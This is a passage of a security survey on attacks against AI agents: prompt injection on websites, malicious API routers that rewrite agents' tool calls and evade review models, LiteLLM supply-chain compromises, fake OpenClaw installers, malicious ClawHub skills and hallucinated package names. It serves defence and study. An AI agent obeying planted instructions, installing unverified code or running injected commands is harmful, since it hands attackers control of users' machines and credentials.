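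*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) argues that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems. Administrators tend to grant read permission more freely than write permission, because reading leaves the file intact. But an agent that reads a poisoned file can pick up new instructions from it, and the agent may have permission to write in many other places.

It is uncertain how far an attack could spread. McCauley and colleagues describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a nearly perfect botnet service because one malicious post might reach millions of agents. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents at the time, but the researchers note that the site couldn't verify whether an account belonged to an agent or a person. Many registered agents may also have been inactive, and the attack would have worked only on agents that read the post and obeyed it.

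They also found more than 17,000 OpenClaw control interfaces reachable from the internet. These normally require a login, but roughly a third had not been patched against a serious vulnerability that let an attacker run commands if the user visited a malicious page. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes another way to collect agents in bulk: an attacker publishes malicious resources and waits for agents to fetch them by mistake. The agents' machines could then mine cryptocurrency or flood websites with traffic.

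### Signs of criminal interest

Investigators have not publicly confirmed any case in which criminals controlled a victim's agent through prompts alone, but such attacks may have gone unrecognized. Rehberger argues that it is extremely difficult to find out why an agent did something without a record of its prompts. A victim without such records might see only that its assistant had sent some unusual emails.

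People are already trying prompt injection outside the laboratory. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint found hidden instructions for AI agents on live websites in April 2026. Google searched a collection that takes in two to three billion web pages a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes Forcepoint's examples. Several seem fairly harmless, such as a false statement about a copyright owner, but others were meant to steal or destroy data. Finding these instructions on websites doesn't show whether any agent followed them.

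Google Cloud has also found malicious settings and instruction files in code repositories, where a coding agent might follow them automatically. Scanners that look for known malware often miss these files because they are valid files that contain harmful instructions.

Criminals are also selling tools for this work. Tarre (2026) reports in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that the security company Proofpoint has seen sellers on closed forums develop and advertise products for indirect prompt injection, some by subscription. These sellers have reason to exaggerate, and an advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works. Nor does it prove that buyers want lasting control of an agent, since a criminal who only wants to steal a password needs the agent to obey just once.

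An attacker who wants lasting control and can make the agent run code is usually better off installing an ordinary implant, which carries out every order exactly. Controlling the agent through prompts makes more sense when the assistant has no shell but can read years of email, or when security software on the machine would catch an implant. Rehberger expects hijacked agents to check in only occasionally and leave information for the attacker to collect, as spies do with dead drops. An attacker who can wait that long can also tolerate an agent that sometimes ignores an order.

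## Malicious routers between an agent and its model

An attacker who controls the API router between an agent and its model can change the model's response before it reaches the agent. The agent's program carries out whatever it receives, so the attack can work even if the model would not follow a planted instruction.

In principle, a malicious router gives an attacker a two-way command channel over a connection the user has approved, because it can insert a command into any model response and read the result in the agent's next request. Researchers have caught routers inserting malicious commands and stealing credentials, but their measurements don't show a router controlling a machine for weeks, as an implant can.

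### Why developers use routers

Developers often use models from several AI companies, each with its own account, bill and request format. A router gives them one key and one address for all of these models. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) lists other reasons for using a router, such as switching to another model when one fails and spreading requests to balance the load. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lists lower prices, easier payment and access to models that providers don't offer in the user's region.

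Some organisations run their own router with LiteLLM, an open-source program. Others use a large commercial service such as OpenRouter, which offers more than 400 models. Small sellers resell cheap access through online marketplaces, and public lists advertise free routers.

An agent set to use a router opens an encrypted connection to it. The router decrypts the request, opens a second encrypted connection to the AI provider and sends the request on. The answer returns the same way. Encryption protects both connections from outsiders, but the router handles everything in readable form, including source code, passwords in files the agent has opened, and the commands the model returns for the agent to run. An attacker who controls the router doesn't have to break any encryption, because the user has set the agent to connect to it.

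Routers can also pass requests to other routers. In an example Crosley cites from the main study of the subject, a developer buys from a Taobao reseller, who buys from an aggregator. The aggregator uses OpenRouter, which sends the request to the company running the model. Each of the four can read and change the traffic, but the developer knows about only the reseller.

### How a router alters an answer

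Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, write the provider's response as r = ⟨text, action⟩, where the text is the explanation a developer reads and the action is the tool call that the agent's program executes. The router delivers r̃ = ρ(q, h, r), where q is the agent's request, h is the conversation so far and ρ is whatever the router does to the response. If the router changes nothing, r̃ = r.

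Suppose a developer asks an agent why a program's tests are failing, and the router adds a harmless extra step to the answer:

| | Provider's response (r) | Delivered response (r̃) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "I'll run the tests first." | "I'll run the tests first." |
| Action | Run the tests | Run the tests, then create an empty file |

The explanation is still true because the agent does run the tests, so a developer who reads only the explanation has no reason to object. The agent's program has no copy of r to compare with r̃, so it would run a harmful extra command in the same way. The command's result also goes back through the router, which could remove it before it reaches the model.

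Fu and colleagues tested this kind of addition along with three other changes. A router can discard the provider's answer and send only its own action, without explanation. It can insert an action and have a model rewrite the explanation to match. Or it can generate a new answer that blends the original with the attacker's action, so that a reviewer can't see where the two were joined.

Training models to resist prompt injection doesn't help here, because the model may have behaved perfectly.

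### What 428 routers did

In April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues published *Your Agent Is Mine*, the first systematic study of malicious routers. They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, executed every tool call it returned, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and running programs. They counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call to use a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

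Nine routers did this, one paid and eight free. Two of the free ones also used triggers to avoid detection. One did nothing malicious for its first 50 requests. The other acted only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval and the project was in one of two programming languages. A customer who tried either router briefly would probably have found nothing wrong.

Liu and colleagues also exposed planted credentials to the routers. Seventeen of the free routers handled planted Amazon cloud credentials that somebody later used. Another free router was linked to the emptying of a cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50. Routers can form chains, so the thief may have been further along the path than the service the researchers signed up to.

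These attacks count as seen in real use because the services were open to the public, and whoever altered the commands or used the credentials presumably thought the researchers were ordinary customers. The sample could contain more malicious routers than the tests found, since a finite set of tests can't set off every possible trigger.

The study provides little evidence that paying for a router makes it safe. Injecting routers made up 3.6% of the paid routers (one of 28) and 2% of the free ones, but a single case is too few for a comparison. None of the paid routers misused the Amazon credentials, but a sample of 28 would show no misuse about 30% of the time even if paid routers were exactly as likely to misuse them as free ones.

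Across the whole sample, 9 of 428 routers (2.1%) injected code. If a developer picked five routers independently and at random from a market with that rate, the chance of picking at least one that injects code would be 1 − (1 − 0.021)⁵, or about 10%.

Developers don't choose routers at random, though, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Many use a few well-known services, which may be much safer than an average entry on a public list. Others choose the lowest price or follow a forum recommendation, which could lead many people to the same bad router. Five resellers may also depend on one upstream supplier, so their risks may not be independent. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and left out enterprise and invitation-only services. The 2.1% is a rate per router in that part of the market and can't be converted into a share of all agent traffic.

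### Decoys in the supply chain

Liu and colleagues ran two further studies to see how a router that seems honest might lead to a bad one. In the first, they leaked an OpenAI key in places where router operators gather. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), which exposed more than seven sessions of the Codex coding agent to whoever held the key. The records couldn't always show whether a router operator or somebody else had taken it.

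They then set up decoy routers with weak security. Crosley reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 network addresses, though many of these attempts may have been routine scanning. More importantly, other services began sending real customers' traffic through the decoys. The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens and received 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions across 398 projects or machines.

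In 401 of those 440 sessions, or 91%, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. An attacker in the researchers' position could have made the agent run an altered command in any of these 401 sessions without using a trigger or a disguise. The sessions came from people whose traffic ended up on insecure relays, who may be less careful than other developers.

Those users hadn't chosen the decoys and couldn't see them. An operator further up the chain had found cheap access and passed the traffic on. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) describes a similar experiment from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer security monitoring project. A researcher set up a decoy model service. Others found it, relabelled it with the names of popular models and listed it in directories of free services. It then received a real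 coding agent's session, including the conversation history.

### A test that found no injected code

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues reported testing 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They examined 3,332 responses to harmless coding and setup questions and found no confirmed cases of injected code.

This doesn't contradict the earlier study. Wu and colleagues sampled a different part of the market, choosing services with English-language websites that accepted cards or PayPal. They sent separate questions with no credentials to steal and never executed the commands that came back, so a router set to attack only during long agent sessions might not have acted. The sample was also small. Even if 2.1% of such routers injected code every time, a random sample of 20 would still contain none of them about 65% of the time.

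In the first round of tests, four routers returned tool calls even though the request had explicitly forbidden them. None did so in the second round. A fault in converting one provider's format to another's could cause this, so it isn't evidence of an attack. But a developer who relies on the request's setting to keep an agent from acting could still get a tool call, so the agent's own program should enforce the restriction.

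Five routers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. They may have added hidden text to the user's request or inflated the count. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell which, but they confirmed that customers of one service paid for the extra tokens.

### What agents do with an altered answer

Fu and colleagues built their own router to test in the laboratory how agents respond to such changes. They used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three real programming problems. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, divided equally among running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and tampering with the outside software a project depends on. They inserted each call once into each problem, giving 1,200 runs per setting.

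Without added safeguards, none of the four agents blocked any malicious action at any of the four levels of subtlety. This 0% defence rate was close to inevitable, because the main tests used modes that let the agents act freely, with nothing in place to block an action.

The stricter modes also blocked nothing. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but that restriction is an instruction to the model, and the router changes the model's answer after the model has sent it. Other modes ask a model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same router, which could interfere with them too. Anthropic's auto mode, which did well against prompt injection in tests the company commissioned, was among the modes that failed.

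Fu and colleagues left out the mode in which Claude Code asks a person to approve each action. The 0% figure therefore doesn't cover a developer who reads every command, although few people do that for long.

The agents often still completed their tasks. In a separate comparison of four underlying models, the completion rate fell by about 1 percentage point with two of them and about 7 points with the other two. A developer who judges a router by whether the software works would probably not notice a problem.

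Fu and colleagues then added two alternative kinds of safeguard to Claude Code. One was an allowlist that permitted only known web domains and software packages. The other was a separate model that reviewed each action and connected directly to its provider, bypassing the router. The table shows the share of malicious actions each safeguard blocked and, in the last column, the share of all blocked actions that were harmless.

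| Safeguard | Answer replaced | Action added | Explanation rewritten | Answer regenerated | Blocked actions that were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
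| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

Three of the four reviewers did clearly worse when the router kept or supplied a plausible explanation. This suggests they relied partly on the explanation, which the attacker controls. A reviewer that saw only the commands might be harder to fool, but it would have less information about their purpose.

The review system didn't examine edits to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 samples. An allowlist of domains and packages can't catch an attack that adds a subtle bug to the project's own code. The test used only three programming problems and ran each combination once, so small differences between reviewers don't mean much, but no safeguard came close to stopping every attack.

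### When an organisation's own router turns hostile

A company can avoid unknown resellers by running its own router, but it then has to trust the software and keep strangers out of it. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) calls these routers prime targets for attackers because they hold keys to many AI accounts in one place.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* reports 95 million downloads of LiteLLM in the preceding month, many of which would have been automated. According to a responder's account, HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack*, LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy, a security scanner that the same attackers had already compromised. The scanner stole the token that let LiteLLM publish to PyPI.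 The malicious versions were available for about 45 minutes.

Liu and colleagues' paper and Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead attribute the attack to dependency confusion, in which a build system fetches an attacker's package in place of a private one with the same name. Crosley disputes this, and the responder's account of the stolen token is more specific. Defenses against dependency confusion wouldn't have stopped an attacker from using a stolen publishing token.

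The malicious code was designed to steal credentials. Williams reports that, according to the cloud security company Wiz, attackers began testing stolen secrets in as little as 24 hours. xgabriel, a developer who blogs about AI software, writes that the recruiting company Mercor confirmed an incident that investigators traced to the compromise. Code running inside a router could also have altered the answers passing through it, but these accounts don't describe any rewritten commands.

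LiteLLM was compromised a second time on 21 October, when its release system published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the project's own account. In May, staff had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. They removed the file and flagged the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token with full control over LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker used that access to steal two engineers' tokens.

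A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. Earlier that week, the project had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. The official system then built and signed the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would have confirmed that the software came from LiteLLM.

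*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's estimate that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was on PyPI. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, and the download count includes automated systems and repeat visits. Both compromises still count as attacks seen in use, because the malicious releases reached the public and attackers tried the stolen credentials.

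An attacker may be able to take over a router without tampering with its software. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a Wiz scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM routers reachable from the internet, of which 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login. Wiz also found a flaw through which someone with such access could run code on the router's server, which would put them in the same position as a malicious operator. The scan doesn't show how many of these routers handled real work, but criminals are looking for them. *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Wiz's decoys recorded real attacks, including credential theft.

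Insiders are a risk too. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a series of flaws, fixed by late April 2026, that let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server. Crosley highlights a later flaw, fixed in August, that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address of their choosing. An organisation that runs its own router must therefore update it promptly, but automatic updates could have installed either of the malicious releases within minutes. Waiting a day or two before installing routine updates would have avoided both, though it would also have left known flaws unpatched for slightly longer.

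### What the remedies prove

A developer wants to know whether the command that arrived is the one the model wrote and whether anyone else has read the traffic. Available and proposed remedies differ in which of these two concerns they address.

| Remedy | What it establishes | Protects commands | Protects secrets in the traffic | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | The command fits the user's rules | Partly | No | User |
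| Anomaly screening | The command looks ordinary | Partly | No | User |
| Transparency log | What the agent sent and received | No, but helps an investigation | No, but shows what was exposed | User |
| Attested hardware | Which program handled the traffic | Yes, if that program is sound | Yes, from the router's operator | Router operator and user |
| Provider-signed response | The provider produced this response | Yes, if the signature also covers the request | No | AI provider and agent developer |

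A policy gate blocks any command that breaks a fixed rule, such as a ban on downloads from unlisted sites. Crosley reports that in Liu and colleagues' tests on artificial data, a gate stopped every altered command of the kinds it was built for and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. It stopped nothing when the attacker knew the rules and used an approved site or a file already on the machine. Fu and colleagues' allowlist blocked 31% to 44% of the attacks it was tested on, but these were much more varied, and most didn't involve unfamiliar sites or packages. The 31% to 44% range is probably a better guide to what a gate achieves by itself.

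Anomaly screening scores each command by how suspicious it looks. At a setting that wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless commands, it caught 89% of plainly altered commands but only half of those in which the router had swapped a software package for a malicious one with a similar name. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of harmless commands, it caught 43.5% of the plain alterations and almost none of the package swaps. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request, so even at 1%, false alarms would interrupt a busy developer several times a day.

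A transparency log keeps a permanent local record of what the agent sent and received, using about 1.26 KB per entry. After an incident, investigators can use it to work out which sessions went through a malicious router and which passwords to replace. The log can't show what the provider originally sent, so an altered session may look entirely normal.

Attested hardware is meant to keep the router's operator from reading the traffic. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a router called AEGIS, in which the user's encrypted connection ends inside an enclave, a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect. The hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that contains a fingerprint of the program running in the enclave. A small component on the user's machine checks that the fingerprint matches the expected one before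 it sends anything readable. The enclave then forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list. The operator can still handle logins and billing outside the enclave.

In laboratory tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues defined, including the theft of secrets, and added about six milliseconds to each request. The operator could still see which account a request used, when it was sent and how long it was.

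Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program isn't malicious. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make that check practical. When they planted ten faults in the code, one AI coding agent found all ten and another found eight. The guarantee also depends on trusting the hardware maker, and the design does not cover attacks that extract secrets from a chip physically or by observing its behaviour.

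The main practical advantage of this approach is that it requires nothing from AI providers. Some companies already sell similar services. Phala's *Attested routing* describes a router that issues a signed receipt for each request. It warns that the user's software must not only read the word "verified" in a receipt but also check the signature, the attestation and the fingerprints of the request and response. Otherwise, the user is still trusting the router.

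The fifth remedy would have the AI provider sign its answers. Liu and colleagues propose a signature covering the model's name, the tool call and a one-time number, chosen by the user's software, that prevents a router from reusing an old answer. The agent would refuse to act if the signature didn't match. The researchers compare the idea to DKIM, which mail servers use to sign email. Crosley reports that the researchers found no major provider offering such signatures.

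A signature can't protect secrets, because the router reads the request before the provider signs anything. It may not fully protect commands either. A router could add its own instructions to the user's request, and the provider would then sign a real answer to the altered request. To prevent this, the signature would also have to cover a fingerprint of the request as the user sent it. Wu and colleagues note that some newer attestation designs link the answer to the request.

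Honest routers would have to change as well. OpenRouter's *Router metadata* lists legitimate features that alter requests or responses, such as compressing long conversations or repairing badly formed answers. Any of these could break a signature. OpenRouter can tell customers which features it applied, but a dishonest router could leave some out of its own report.

Providers may have little reason to add signatures, which would mainly help people who buy access through someone else, including resellers the provider never approved. A provider might reasonably tell customers to connect directly, which removes the router from the path and is the best choice for anyone who can do it. Many people use cheap routers because price or location prevents them from connecting directly. For them, an attested router offers more protection than the other remedies, but a reseller who makes money from customers'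 secrets has no reason to offer one.

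## Malicious skills, tools and installers that plant relays

A malicious router can alter an agent's commands only while the agent's traffic passes through it. Code installed on the agent's own machine gives attackers more lasting access, because it can keep running after the agent stops. Attackers can deliver this code through the agent program's installer, the skills and tools that many users add later, or the software that coding agents download for their owners. Coding agents take the names of that software from memory or from documentation. The hostile code usually runs with the permissions of whoever installed it.

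The code turns the machine into a relay by opening a connection to the attacker's server and keeping it open. The attacker sends traffic down that connection, and the machine passes it on to the real destination and returns the replies. A machine on a home or office connection becomes a residential proxy. The relay doesn't require an AI model, and it can keep running after the owner deletes the agent.

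### The fake OpenClaw installers

In February 2026, a relay of this kind reached people who were trying to install OpenClaw. Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!* describes an infection that the security company investigated on 9 February. The user had searched Bing for a Windows version of OpenClaw, and Bing's AI-generated suggestion linked to a new GitHub repository called openclaw-installer. Most of the repository's source code came from a legitimate Cloudflare project, but the downloadable program was unrelated to it, so a user who checked the code first would have found little wrong.

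On Windows, the program installed a proxy called GhostSocks and several information stealers, which collect passwords and other valuable data. The Mac instructions led to a different stealer. GhostSocks started whenever the user logged in. It had two server addresses built in and downloaded more for later use. Huntress lists 20 in all. Blocking only the two built-in addresses would not have been enough on a machine that had already downloaded the others.

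The proxy makes the stolen passwords more useful. A login from an unfamiliar country may trigger a fraud check or a request for further proof of identity. A thief who connects through the victim's computer appears to be at the victim's usual IP address and may avoid both. Attackers can also route other attacks through the machine. The Black Basta ransomware group had previously used GhostSocks to keep its access to victims' systems.

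This case counts as seen in use because the malware reached a customer's machine. Huntress doesn't say how many other people ran the installer or describe any attacker's traffic passing through the proxy. Security software on that machine quarantined many of the malicious files. GitHub removed the repositories within eight hours of Huntress's report, but a copy appeared under a new account the day after the original came down.

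The attackers exploited OpenClaw's popularity without subverting the agent itself, so a victim could end up with a stealer and a proxy without ever running OpenClaw. Huntress also found a similar fake installer for ComfyUI, an image-generation program, dating from December 2025, so any popular software might have worked as a lure. In IT Brew's *New vulnerability in open-source repositories uses fake OpenClaw install to attack* (2026), security researcher Minton calls the fake installers "a separate issue" from malicious skills. The two need different remedies, since even perfect checks on a marketplace's skills would not stop a fake copy of the agent program.

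### Later installers and borrowed relays

Netskope's *OpenClaw's Hologram*, published on 7 May 2026, describes two later waves of the campaign and attributes them to the same developer because the programs shared a build environment and an internal project name. Netskope did not find GhostSocks in either wave. The malware mainly targeted credentials and had a list of 250 browser extensions to steal from, including 201 cryptocurrency wallets. It used relays to hide the attacker's servers, whereas GhostSocks had turned the victim's machine into a relay.

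The malware read the address of its main command server from the public description of a Telegram channel. If defenders blocked that server, the operator could put a new address in the description, and the malware would pick it up at a later check-in. The malware also reported each infection to the operator's Telegram account through Hookdeck, a commercial service that receives and forwards automated web messages. Hookdeck held the operator's Telegram login token, so investigators could not recover it from traffic recorded on the victim's network. Check-ins with a backup server also went through Hookdeck.

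Hookdeck carried reports and check-ins, but the main command connection went to a server under a Brazilian law firm's domain. Netskope believes the attacker had hijacked that domain. The malware contacted the server every 5 to 30 seconds. Hookdeck closed the account on the day Netskope reported it, but the attacker had already replaced the main server, the backup server and the Telegram channel.

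Netskope doesn't report a confirmed victim of these later waves. They are best classed as code samples in active distribution, although the command server was live and sent Netskope's test machine another program. Intel 471, a threat intelligence company, described two more campaigns in which other criminals used OpenClaw's popularity to spread information stealers.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

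Malicious skills depend on the agent to run their scripts or follow their instructions. ClawHub, the official marketplace for OpenClaw skills, listed more than 56,000 skills in April 2026.

Counts of malicious skills on ClawHub vary widely. *ClawdPwned*, a study presented at a workshop of the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, checked 2,556 public skills against a standard list of AI security risks and judged 49 (1.9%) likely malicious. It reports that OpenClaw had 141,000 GitHub stars, which dates the audit to early 2026. A better-known figure, 341, comes from the title of an investigation by the security company Koi. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* cites the same investigation for a total of 824, presumably because Koi kept adding to its count. Other reported totals include 386 and 1,184. These figures don't show whether the problem was getting better or worse, because the marketplace was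 growing quickly and a total can't be converted to a rate without the number of skills examined.

Sources also differ on what counts as malicious. *ClawdPwned* lists a skill called wake-up as malicious because it puts outside content into an agent's memory. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes what appears to be the same skill as probably an art project or social experiment, though one with a dangerous mechanism.

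None of these totals separates skills that open a remote channel from those that only steal data. *ClawdPwned* reports that 92.4% involved disclosing sensitive information and 69.6% fetched and ran outside code. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of skills out of 49, so the study must have used a different base. The categories also overlap, and the fetched code could be a stealer, a remote-control program or both.

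VirusTotal's five examples, published on 5 February 2026, give more detail about individual skills.

| Apparent purpose | Hidden or risky action | Remote channel |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-market odds | Opens a live command session for the attacker | Yes |
| "Collective consciousness" for agents (wake-up) | Tells the agent to check in with a server every four hours and recruit other agents | Yes, through the agent |
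| Weather report | Adds the attacker's key to the machine's list of permitted logins | Only if the machine accepts remote logins |
| Weather data | Sends the user's stored keys to an outside address | No, theft only |
| "AI religion" | Writes itself into the agent's standing instructions | No |

VirusTotal chose these five skills to illustrate different techniques, so the fact that two of them open channels doesn't show how common channels are. It doesn't identify victims, and it describes the login-key skill as a proof of concept. None of the five was built as a proxy, but an attacker with a live command session can install one. The prediction-market skill was well suited to providing that session because it contained more than 460 lines of working code for its advertised purpose, and the hostile part ran as soon as the agent loaded the program, even just to read the help page.

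### Tools that work as advertised

Users who test a new tool usually conclude that it's safe if it does its job. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied in the laboratory how well scanners catch harmful code inside tools that still work. They defined 13 harmful behaviours, such as copying credentials, deleting files and hijacking the processor, and had coding models write 100 small programs for each. An automated checker ran every program to confirm that it caused the intended harm, and rejected any that were too similar to earlier ones. The researchers then inserted these programs into 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces so that the harmful code would run each time an agent used the tool.

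Hu and colleagues ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all of them still worked as advertised while also causing the harm. Models with their safety training intact could also write the malicious programs, and the commercial models cost one to three cents per program.

None of the 13 behaviours is a relay. The closest is downloading a program from an attacker's server, which is how a proxy such as GhostSocks might arrive. The table below averages the results for altered tools across all 13 behaviours, gives the download behaviour separately, and shows each scanner's false-alarm rate on 1,147 harmless software projects.

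| Scanner | Missed, all behaviours | Missed, remote download | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 14% | 6% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 57% | 63% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 63% | 45% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 63% | 20% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 63% | 64% | 36% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 8% | 5% | 66% |

VirusTotal combines many antivirus engines, which mostly recognise known malware, but these programs were new. Bandit caught many of the attacks, but it also flagged most of the harmless projects. A marketplace that blocked everything flagged by any scanner would stop most of the attacks, but it would also block about two thirds of the harmless projects.

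Cisco's scanner is the exception. It caught four fifths of the remote downloads and almost never raised a false alarm, although it was nearly useless against several other behaviours. A marketplace worried mainly about relays could benefit from such a scanner, but it would still need other checks, because an attacker who can test against the scanner before uploading has a good chance of finding a version that passes.

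### Names that models invent

Attackers also need people or agents to install their code. One method is to find out which names AI models tend to invent, then register those names. *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, by researchers at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and Intuit, calls this "HalluSquatting", from "hallucination" and "squatting". The researchers tested it on GitHub projects and ClawHub skills.

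A GitHub address contains the owner's name as well as the project's, but people often remember only the project. The researchers asked six models for the command to download each of ten recent, popular projects. The models gave the wrong address in 92.4% of answers, compared with 0.9% for five famous older projects that the models had probably seen in training. An attacker couldn't have used most of the wrong addresses, because the account name was already taken or was an obvious placeholder. But in 27% of answers about recent projects, the model named an account that didn't exist and that anyone could have registered.

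On ClawHub, assistants often dropped a word from a skill's name or turned its display name into an identifier that nobody had registered. OpenClaw failed to install the marketplace's second most downloaded skill, which had 212,000 installs, in all 40 attempts across four models. In 38 of those attempts, it settled on the same unregistered name. In a wider test with one model, 127 of 140 requests for 14 skills (91%) led to unregistered names. The researchers had picked those skills because their names were easy to confuse, so the rate doesn't apply to ClawHub as a whole.

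They then measured complete attacks on their own machines, with 20 attempts for each coding agent and 10 for each personal assistant. For the personal assistants, they multiplied the results of two separate tests, one of installation and one of whether the hostile code ran.

| Agent and model | Fetched the planted resource | Fetched it and ran hostile code |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% | 25% |
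| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 85% | 30% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 50% | 20% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 100% | 65% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 35% | 35% |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro | 55% | 45% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | 100% | 40% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 80% |
| ZeroClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| NanoClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

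The coding agents ran a script that copied stored credentials to the researchers' server. The personal assistants opened a remote command session, which is closer to what someone building a relay network would want. GPT-5.4 Codex was the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused. All the coding tests used one project whose invented address was easy to predict, and newer models have since replaced most of those in the table. The attack can work against many products, but the rates don't measure how often it would succeed against an ordinary user.

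A second study suggests that agents invent skill names even when nobody has asked for a particular skill. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 requests for skill recommendations to 12 combinations of models and agents. On average, more than a third of the distinct names each combination recommended did not exist, with rates ranging from 6.5% to 62%. These rates count each name once, so they don't measure how likely a user is to get a false name. Claude Code, for instance, recommended nothing for 91% of the requests and produced only 81 different false names.

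Attackers need mistakes to be predictable, and Yuan and colleagues found that many were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its most common false name in 7.8 out of 10 attempts on average. Across seven of the combinations, 500 names would have covered 57% of the false recommendations. In a harmless demonstration, the researchers published a skill on GitHub under one of these names. Claude Code recommended the name and, when told to install it, found and installed the planted skill.

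The two studies differ on whether web search helps. With Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the GitHub addresses were correct when the agent searched first, and 99.1% were wrong when it didn't. Yuan and colleagues told most of their systems to search and still found many false names. This is probably because a search for a specific project finds that project, while a search for a plausible phrase such as "file system operations" finds thousands of pages on the subject, none of which proves that a skill of that name exists. An agent choosing a skill has to check the marketplace's own list. When Yuan and colleagues limited four models to names retrieved from a list of real skills, the false-name rate fell from 40.8% to 3.2%, but even the best model named the right skill only about one time in six.

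Models also invent web domains, which attackers can register. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "phantom squatting".

### Unclaimed names in company documentation

An agent can also install a stranger's code by correctly following a real company's instructions. Many websites publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site for AI systems and links to its important pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files and found that a few contained prompt injections. A file without a prompt injection can still be dangerous if it mentions a software package or domain that nobody owns.

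*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a test in which an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 of them (1.9%), an llms.txt file or its longer companion, llms-full.txt, pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain. The start-up registered a handful of these names and published packages that contacted its server when a machine ran them.

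A machine at a Fortune 500 company did so within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed from other large companies and start-ups. Records of which programs started the installations showed that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were involved. This was a demonstration using packages that researchers controlled, but it ran on real corporate networks. It is stronger evidence than the HalluSquatting trials that agents will install unknown code in ordinary use. An attacker's package could have installed a proxy at the same moment.

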